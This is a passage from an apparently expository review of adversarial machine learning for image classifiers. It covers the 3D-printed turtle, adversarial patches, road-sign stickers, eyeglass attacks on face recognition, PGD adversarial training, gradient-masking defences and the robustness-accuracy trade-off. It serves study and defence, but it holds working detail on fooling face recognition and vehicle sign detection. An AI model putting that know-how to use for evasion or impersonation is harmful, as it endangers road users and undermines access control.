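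No program can check every possible view, so at each step it averages the gradients over a random batch of views. Suppose that brightening one spot changes the loss by −0.5 and −0.3 in two front views and by +0.6 and +0.4 in two side views. The average is +0.05, so the program barely changes that spot. It mostly makes changes that help a little from every view. Sharif and colleagues used the same principle for their eyeglass frames, but over a much narrower range of views.

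Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial example generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations. The method also does not guarantee that the example will work from views outside the chosen range.

### The turtle and the baseball

The method worked very well on flat pictures. Athalye's team attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target, and tested them under random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in size, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. Inception v3 gave the target label in 96.4 per cent of views on average.

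Solid objects are harder, because turning one hides part of the pattern and brings another part into view. The team treated rendering the object as one more transformation and changed only its surface colours. Across ten simulated objects with 20 targets each, the average success rate was 83.4 per cent. They then had two of the objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier had recognised ordinary prints of the same objects every time.

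| Object | Chosen target | Labelled as target | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

These results come from two objects, which the team photographed from viewpoints chosen by hand. The calculation covered every rotation but only a small range of camera distances, from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The turtle is therefore strong evidence against Lu and colleagues on angle but weak evidence on distance, their main concern.

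When the classifier did not call the turtle a rifle, its most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The calculation had rewarded only one target class for each object, but the colours apparently moved the network's internal representation towards a group of related classes. That is more than one would expect from an accident at a single decision boundary. However, nobody checked whether the network uses anything like the turtle's pattern to recognise real rifles.

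### What a visible patch tests

With faint noise, every part of the picture contributes a little to the wrong answer, so a successful attack doesn't show how much one part counts relative to another. A patch covers only a small region and leaves the original object in plain view, so it can show whether that region outweighs the rest of the picture. In the eyeglass attacks, the frames had already outweighed the rest of the face, for one wearer at a time.

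Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) removed that restriction in *Adversarial Patch*. They averaged the loss over many photographs, as well as over positions, sizes and rotations of the patch, to produce one pattern that pushes a classifier towards a chosen class in almost any scene. In a demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

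The banana's probability can fall even if its logit stays the same. Suppose the banana's logit is 10 and the toaster's is 4, with everything else negligible, so the banana's probability is about 0.998. If the patch raises the toaster's logit to 15 without changing the banana's, the banana's probability drops to 0.007. The published probabilities therefore cannot show whether the patch added evidence for the toaster or removed evidence for the banana.

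Brown and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind. An ImageNet photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so training teaches the network to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object. If they are right, an object detector should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana. They expected this result but did not test it.

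The experiment included a good control, a picture of a real toaster inserted instead of the patch. In tests on 400 photographs at each of several sizes, the real toaster was much less effective than the patches. The toaster logit therefore responds more strongly to something in the patch than to what people recognise as a toaster. A patch computed on four networks also misled a fifth, though it had to be larger. A printed patch misled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

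### Stickers on road signs

The dispute returned to cars with a study of road signs by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They used black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art, meant to make a classifier label the sign as a speed limit sign. They calculated the sticker pattern by averaging over real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes, since simulation alone may miss physical effects. They trained two classifiers, one on American signs and one mainly on German ones, and tested each from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and then from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour.

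| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary percentages come from one photograph per position, so 80 per cent means 12 out of 15. Some successes were narrow. At five feet and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the speed limit a score of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

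The team also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classification. With rougher, partly random crops, the targeted success rate averaged 70 per cent on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) criticised the hand cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A close crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find the sign and never frames it exactly, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place each time. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

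Lu, Sibai and Fabry cautioned that detectors might still be vulnerable, and two months later they showed it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Their patterns, some of them on physical objects, misled both detectors, but the perturbations had to be large. One reason, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), is that the camera has to be able to pick up the pattern.

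The sticker team also replied, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 proposes 1,805 boxes for each picture, and any of them could contain the sign. The team therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and varied the sign's size and position during the calculation. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5 per cent of video frames with a poster and 63.5 per cent with stickers. The same poster, made to fool YOLO v2, also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9 per cent of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2 per cent outdoors.

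So the original objection was wrong about networks in general, but it has held up better for cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. They computed the patterns on public models because the cars' own software is closed. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers. But the attacks were completely reliable against one particular function.

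Part of the gap is probably ordinary failure to transfer, but Wang and colleagues identified another cause. Once these systems detect a sign, they keep it in memory until the car has passed, so an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs only one success, so even a 10 per cent chance at each moment gives it about an 88 per cent chance overall. A detector that misses a stickered sign in 63.5 per cent of frames still finds it in more than a third of them, and a single detection may be enough for a system with this kind of memory.

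Another complaint is that the attacker is unrealistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Cars also have to cope with signs that the wind has blown over. This is a fair point about road safety, but the sticker experiment is still informative because, unlike a bag, the stickers leave the sign's shape, colour and most of its lettering visible, and the classifier still classifies the sign as something else.

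### From a list of names to a comparison of faces

The networks that Sharif and colleagues retrained classified each face as one of 10 or 143 people. Many newer systems have no fixed set of names, because a phone or an entrance gate has to accept a new user without retraining the network. Instead, the network turns each face into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The system stores one embedding when someone enrols, and later accepts a face if its embedding is similar enough to the stored one. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

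Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and Anna's and Ben's stored embeddings are 100 degrees apart. Anna puts on patterned frames that turn her embedding 65 degrees away from her stored one. The similarity between the two is now 0.42, so the system rejects her and she has dodged it. If her embedding turned directly towards Ben's, it is 35 degrees from his, with a similarity of 0.82, and she has impersonated him too. If it turned in the opposite direction, she matches neither. A turn of 50 degrees towards Ben's embedding would give a similarity of 0.64 to both, and the system would accept her as either person, which a classifier that outputs a single name cannot do.

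The change affects the two kinds of attack differently. For dodging, another person no longer has to score highest, and the attacker's embedding only has to move far enough from the stored one. For impersonation, the attacker now needs a photograph of the target or the target's embedding, neither of which the 2016 frames required, because the network has no output for the target's name. The systems are otherwise similar. The older recognisers also turned a face into a list of features before matching it to a name, so there was little reason to expect that removing the last stage would remove the sensitivity to adversarial changes.

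*FaceSec* (2021) evaluated five face recognition systems against attacks that included patterned accessories. Systems that compare embeddings were more vulnerable than those with a fixed list of people. For an attacker without access to the system, knowing the network's architecture was considerably more useful than knowing its training data. Patterned face masks were usually more effective than the other attacks, which makes sense if a pattern works better when it covers more of the face.

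*Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested another possible protection, the near-infrared cameras used in some access-control systems. These cameras do not record visible colours. People had supposed that systems using them would be harder to attack because their images vary less and contain fewer numbers. When people wore accessories that Cohen and Sharif had designed for such cameras, almost all the physical dodging attempts succeeded, even against models with defences. The vulnerability of the 2016 recognisers therefore did not depend on colour.

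Any dodging rate measured on an embedding system needs the plain-glasses control from the previous section, perhaps more than before, because the system may hold only one photograph of each person. If that photograph shows a bare face, ordinary glasses will also shift the embedding somewhat, and a system with a strict threshold may reject the wearer without any attack.

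## Training classifiers on attacked images

An obvious defence is to add attacked images to the training set with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues developed it into the form of adversarial training that most later defences build on.

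### The worst case within a budget

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues instead lower the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker can make:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each training image *x* with label *y*, the inner part searches for the perturbation δ within the budget ε that maximizes the loss *L*. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that loss. If training could make the loss small for every such perturbation of every image, no attack within the budget would succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

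Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the image. It computes the input gradient there and shifts every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has left the budget or the range from 0 to 1, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed value, which is the "projection". It then computes a new gradient and repeats:

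$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π stands for the projection. The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels out of 255.

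### One training step on two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and a linear classifier has to tell cats from dogs. In a typical cat, the left pixel is 0.8 and the right one 0.55. In a typical dog, they are 0.2 and 0.45. The classifier currently computes

score = 2 × (left − 0.5) + 10 × (right − 0.5)

and labels the picture "cat" if the score is positive. A typical cat scores 1.1, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.75. Most of the weight is on the right pixel, where the two classes hardly differ.

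Let the budget be 0.1 and the step size 0.06. The table follows PGD from a random start.

| Stage | Change to left pixel | Change to right pixel | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Random start | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After step 1 | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| After step 2 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| After step 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

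In step 2, the right pixel's change would have reached −0.15, so the projection brought it back to −0.10. The same happened to the left pixel in step 3. The classifier now labels the picture "dog".

The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on this attacked picture, still labelled "cat". With a step size of 10, the left weight rises from 2 to 3.05 and the right weight falls from 10 to 9.74. A training step on the unaltered picture would have raised both weights, to 2.75 and 10.12. Over many rounds, adversarial training pushes the right weight towards zero. Typical cats and dogs differ by only 0.1 in the right pixel, and the attacker can shift that pixel by the same amount.

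### Whether PGD finds the worst case

A deep network's loss has many peaks within the budget, and each run of PGD climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found peaks that were far apart but of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They could not rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

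The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step attacks at a large budget, the network adapted to the narrow range of pictures those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every digit the same label, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered digits.

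The table shows the accuracy of the large networks.

| Training and test images | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack (white-box) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, PGD as in training (white-box) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training, strongest PGD (white-box) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
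| Adversarial training, PGD computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

For comparison, the one-step attack alone reduced the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4 per cent. MNIST is probably easier to defend because its pixels are mostly close to black or white, and a shift of 0.3 leaves them on the same side of mid-grey. On CIFAR-10, the trained network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

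Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it. On MNIST, an attack with more steps and 20 random restarts lowered the measured accuracy by almost four percentage points.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Many other defences looked better than this when their designers tested them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. A classifier with masked gradients still has adversarial examples close to its images, but an attacker can't find them by following its input gradient.

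Rounding is a simple way to mask a gradient. Suppose a program rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels of 0.84 and 0.841 both become 0.8, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But a shift to 0.86 changes the rounded value to 0.9, and the network that receives the rounded values is as easy to mislead as before.

Athalye and colleagues got around this kind of defence by replacing the step that blocked the gradient, such as rounding, with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They still used the original step when classifying the picture. Often the approximation can leave the picture unchanged. Other defences altered each picture at random, so the gradient differed every time. Against these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws, the same method that produced the 3D-printed turtle. A third group of defences ran the picture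 through a long cleaning process that made the gradient vanish or explode. For these, the researchers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent, and partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55 per cent. Two other defences did not rely on masked gradients. Mądry and colleagues' network kept an accuracy of 47 per cent on CIFAR-10, and a variant of adversarial training kept 15 per cent against perturbations limited to about half the size.

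Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients.

| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated-step ones | The repeated attack has more chances to raise the loss, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
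| An attack with no budget fails on some images | Any classifier fails if the attacker can replace the whole picture |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | The gradient should be the better guide |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allowed |

Mądry and colleagues had used similar reasoning to show that one claim was exaggerated. Another team, which had tested only the one-step attack, reported 70 per cent accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.7. But an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a plain grey square.

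Passing all five tests does not prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might not cover every case.

Most researchers now also run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, lists them as two versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can expose gradient masking. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On its late-2020 list, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent, less than two percentage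 points below the original figure. Four published defences on the same list scored below 1.5 per cent, and an undefended network scored zero.

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, so *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. These take a lot of work and nobody can standardise them. Even adversarial training can mask gradients. *Auto-ART* cites a finding that this happens under some settings with TRADES, a popular variant whose loss combines a term for unaltered images with one for attacked images.

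### Gradients that look like objects

An ordinary classifier's input gradient usually looks like noise when displayed as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarially trained networks respond to patterns much closer to the ones people perceive, and that their gradients show recognisable parts of the object.

The difference is clearest when an attacker changes an image far more than the usual limit allows. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that raising an ordinary classifier's probability for a class produces changes people can't see or interpret, while doing the same with an adversarially trained classifier produces features of that class. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) ran targeted PGD on an adversarially trained classifier and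 produced images resembling the target class. It used the same simple procedure for several image-editing and image-generation tasks that usually need a GAN or another specialised model.

The two-pixel example suggests why. A linear classifier's input gradient is proportional to its weights, so before adversarial training, most of the gradient is on the right pixel, where cats and dogs look almost the same. As adversarial training lowers the right pixel's weight, more of the gradient falls on the left pixel, where the difference is large enough to see. In a photograph, the patterns that remain would be those too large for an attack to reverse within its budget, such as outlines and large areas of colour.

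These pictures are better evidence of what a classifier uses than the turtle's colours. The classifier's score for "dog" rises as dog-like patterns appear, and ordinary photographs of dogs contain such patterns too. But the classifier may also use other features. If it still relied on snow to recognise penguins, a large perturbation towards "penguin" might add snow.

*MAGIC* (2022), which generates images with a classifier, found that a strongly robust classifier tended to neglect fine edges and details. It instead used an ImageNet classifier trained with an L2 budget of only 0.05, to keep the accuracy of ordinary training while still getting structured gradients. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, that budget changes each colour value by about a thirtieth of one brightness step. Training with such a small budget offers no useful protection, so recognisable gradients do not show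 that a classifier is secure.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images by about eight percentage points, which is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of these comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Leaving those out changes the gaps little, except on CIFAR-100, where the gap falls to 14 points.

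Accuracy on unattacked images falls as the training budget grows. The table shows results from *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* for a classifier that recognises ten people. Training started with a small budget, which was doubled in stages. Budgets are given in pixel-value steps out of 255, and the attack is PGD with 20 iterations.

| Final training budget | Unaltered photographs | Attack with budget 8 | Attack with budget 16 |
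|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.94% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.45% | 46.60% | 5.11% |
| 8 | 96.17% | 69.36% | 9.57% |
| 16 | 90.64% | 73.62% | 35.96% |
| 32 | 80.85% | 63.82% | 43.62% |

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable on certain kinds of data, however good the training. As an invented example, suppose an animal's outline indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time, and no perturbation of the allowed size can alter it. Another 2,500 pixels have an average value of 0.51 in cats and 0.49 in dogs, with random variation of 0.2. One such pixel indicates the right class only 52 per cent of the time, but the average of all 2,500 does so 99.4 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift each pixel by 0.02, or about five steps out of 255, can make a cat's pixels statistically identical to a dog's.

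The outline is misleading in 10 per cent of pictures, so any classifier that is right on 99 per cent of unaltered pictures must follow the pixels against the outline in at least nine out of ten of those misleading cases. An attacked cat with a normal outline looks just like an unaltered dog with a misleading one, so the classifier will label at least nine out of ten such cats as dogs. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 9 per cent. A classifier that uses only the outline is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the pictures are attacked. More data or a larger network would not remove this conflict, because the pixels do predict the class and the attacker can reverse them.

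*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related pattern in ordinary networks. It attacked 18 ImageNet models, and the more accurate ones could be misled with smaller perturbations. On its fitted curve, the L-infinity size of the perturbation falls by half, from about 0.033 to 0.016, as accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent. The paper suggests that a model has to be sensitive to small differences to tell similar dog breeds apart. The models also differ in many other ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

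The main counter-argument is that the classes may not overlap in photographs as they do in the invented example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. For example, if no picture of a cat is within two budgets of any picture of a dog, a perturbed picture of a cat is always nearer to the original than to any picture of a dog. A rule that gives every image the label of the nearest possible picture would then never make a mistake. On this view, the lost accuracy is a fault of current training methods. However, the proof does not show how to find such a classifier from a limited set of training images.

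Bunzel's figures give the counter-argument some support. The robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35 per cent. In two comparisons, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points. But ordinary models have improved too, and some of Bunzel's baselines use older training recipes. The defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which the paper describes as a common trade-off.

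The two arguments are compatible because one concerns data with overlapping classes and the other data with separate classes. Which one applies depends on whether an allowed perturbation can turn a photograph of one thing into a picture of another.

### The best robust accuracy so far

When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. The most robust models all used MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training.

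| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

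It took about seven years to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46 to 75 per cent, largely with bigger networks and more training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality it reduces to

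$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. (Here α is a fitted constant, unrelated to the step size of PGD.) As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only *E* remains. The fitted value of *E* corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to choose the network size and the amount of data, and reached 73.71 per cent, a record at the time. But they estimate that getting to about 90 per cent would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest training runs, which used a little over 10²¹ operations, and a better training method could change it.

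To compare this limit with human accuracy, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They labelled about 64 per cent correctly. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, very close to the predicted limit for networks.

The match may be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46 per cent does not measure human robustness in the way that robust accuracy measures a network's. The figure would also change if the images came from an attack on a different network.

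The network misclassified 2,629 images, and the team judged 727 of them "invalid" because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to most of the people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49 per cent, still well below the estimate of 96.46 per cent for people.

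These images are also relevant to the dispute about accuracy. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into something people would label differently, the classes are not fully separated at that budget. A classifier that still labels such a picture "horse" is arguably wrong.

### Defences against the eyeglass frames

The robust accuracies above are all for small changes spread over the whole picture, and training on such changes protects poorly against Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames. In the tests in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, the best classifier trained this way, with a budget of 8/255, was less than 40 per cent accurate against strong frame attacks and less than 70 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs. The classifiers trained in stages, which did well in the table of budgets above, were more accurate on unaltered faces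 but much easier to mislead with frames.

Randomised smoothing did worse. This defence adds random noise to many copies of a picture, 1,000 in this case, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. A small perturbation hardly changes the result, but against the frames, accuracy was below 20 per cent even for fairly weak attacks and often close to zero for strong ones.

The size of the change explains much of this. The frames cover about 3,260 pixels, or 9,780 colour values. If the attacker shifts each value by half its range, the perturbation has an L2 size of about 49. The paper also tested the defences against the ordinary L2 attacks they were designed for. Those attacks went up to size 3, where the version with the most noise still got 83 per cent of faces right.

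The paper instead proposes training against a different attack, in which the attacker places a rectangle anywhere in the picture and fills it with any pattern. To compute the attack, a program slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture, finds the position that raises the loss most, and then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. A faster version uses the input gradient to shortlist 30 positions for faces and 10 for road signs. Training then follows Mądry and colleagues' method, with these pictures as the worst cases.

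For faces, the rectangles covered about 10 per cent of the picture. The resulting classifiers withstood the eyeglass frames much better than those using either older defence, even though the frames are not rectangular and never appeared in training. Rectangles of other shapes but about the same area gave similar results. The classifiers also resisted adversarial patches covering up to 20 per cent of the picture.

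The paper ran the same comparison on 40 stop signs with simulated stickers.

| Defence | Accuracy under strong sticker attacks |
|---|---|
| Best adversarial training with small changes | below 50% |
| Best randomised smoothing | slightly above 60% |
| Rectangles, faster search | about 85% |
| Rectangles, full search | over 90% |

The classifier trained on rectangles still recognised every unaltered stop sign and correctly classified about 95 per cent of all road signs in the dataset. All of these attacks were digital. The frame and sticker attacks were also untargeted, so the results do not cover impersonation with eyeglass frames.

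Training on small changes across the whole image teaches a classifier to rely less on faint patterns, while training on rectangles placed anywhere teaches it not to depend on any one part of the picture. Training on rectangles might therefore have helped with Sharif's glasses in 2016, if the network really did treat the glasses as a sign of who he was. With a rectangle over his eyes, the network would have had to recognise him from the rest of the picture.

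## Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when a faint perturbation makes a network call a cat a "dog", the perturbation contains real evidence for "dog". In their view, photographs are full of faint patterns that predict the class, and networks learn them during ordinary training, although people cannot see them. An attack replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another and leaves the visible ones almost unchanged.

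The first section described a way to test claims about prediction like this one, which is to give another model only the pattern and see whether it labels new, unaltered images better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues did this by building new training sets from old ones.

### Useful features and fragile ones

They define their terms for two classes, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some ρ above zero

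$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows. For some γ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" means the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ, even zero, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

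In the previous section's invented animals, for example, the outline indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time, and 2,500 of the pixels each average 0.51 in cats and 0.49 in dogs, with random variation of 0.2. Cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1. The feature is the average of the 2,500 pixels minus 0.5, divided by 0.0108 to get the right scale. It is 0.01 / 0.0108, or 0.93, in a typical cat and −0.93 in a typical dog, so its usefulness is 0.93. The attacker then darkens every pixel of a cat by 0.02 and brightens every pixel of a dog by the same amount.

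| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2,500 pixels | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Outline | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The pixel average is the better guide on unaltered pictures, but the attack exactly reverses it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that if a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its usefulness after the attack is its original usefulness minus the budget times its sensitivity. Here the sensitivity is about 93 per unit of brightness, so a budget of 0.02 changes the usefulness from 0.93 to 0.93 − 0.02 × 93, or about −0.93. The feature stops being useful at a budget of 0.01, which is between two and three brightness steps out of 255.

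In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and outputs the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it doesn't favor the outline.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out one case exactly, in which each measurement follows a bell curve. Suppose the first measurement averages +1 in cats and −1 in dogs with a variance of 1, and the second averages +0.1 and −0.1 with a variance of 0.001. The second is much the better guide, right about 99.9 per cent of the time against 84 per cent, though a change of 0.2 reverses it. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. Adversarial training has the effect of replacing each variance σ² with a larger one:

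$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

The term 1/λ grows with the training budget. If it is 0.1, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.11, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.90. The classifier now gives the fragile measurement only slightly more weight than the other one.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. If the outline is added to a second feature that predicts nothing but that an attacker can shift by 3 units, and the sum is divided by √2 to restore the scale, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.57, or −1.56 under attack. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its information about the class comes from the outline. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their second experiment rules them out as an explanation.

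### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network

The first experiment tries to remove the fragile features from a training set. Ilyas and colleagues began with a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image *x* they took a second training image at random, whatever its class, and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to *x*:

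$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here *g* gives the outputs of that layer and $x_r$ is the rebuilt picture, which receives the label of *x*. Only the patterns that the robust network responds to should still predict the label, because any others are left over from the random starting image and are unrelated to it.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures, with no attacks during training, and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they rebuilt a second set of pictures using a network also trained without attacks. These pictures looked more like their random starting images than like the images whose labels they carried.

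| Training | Unaltered test images | Attack with L2 budget 0.25 | Attack with L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
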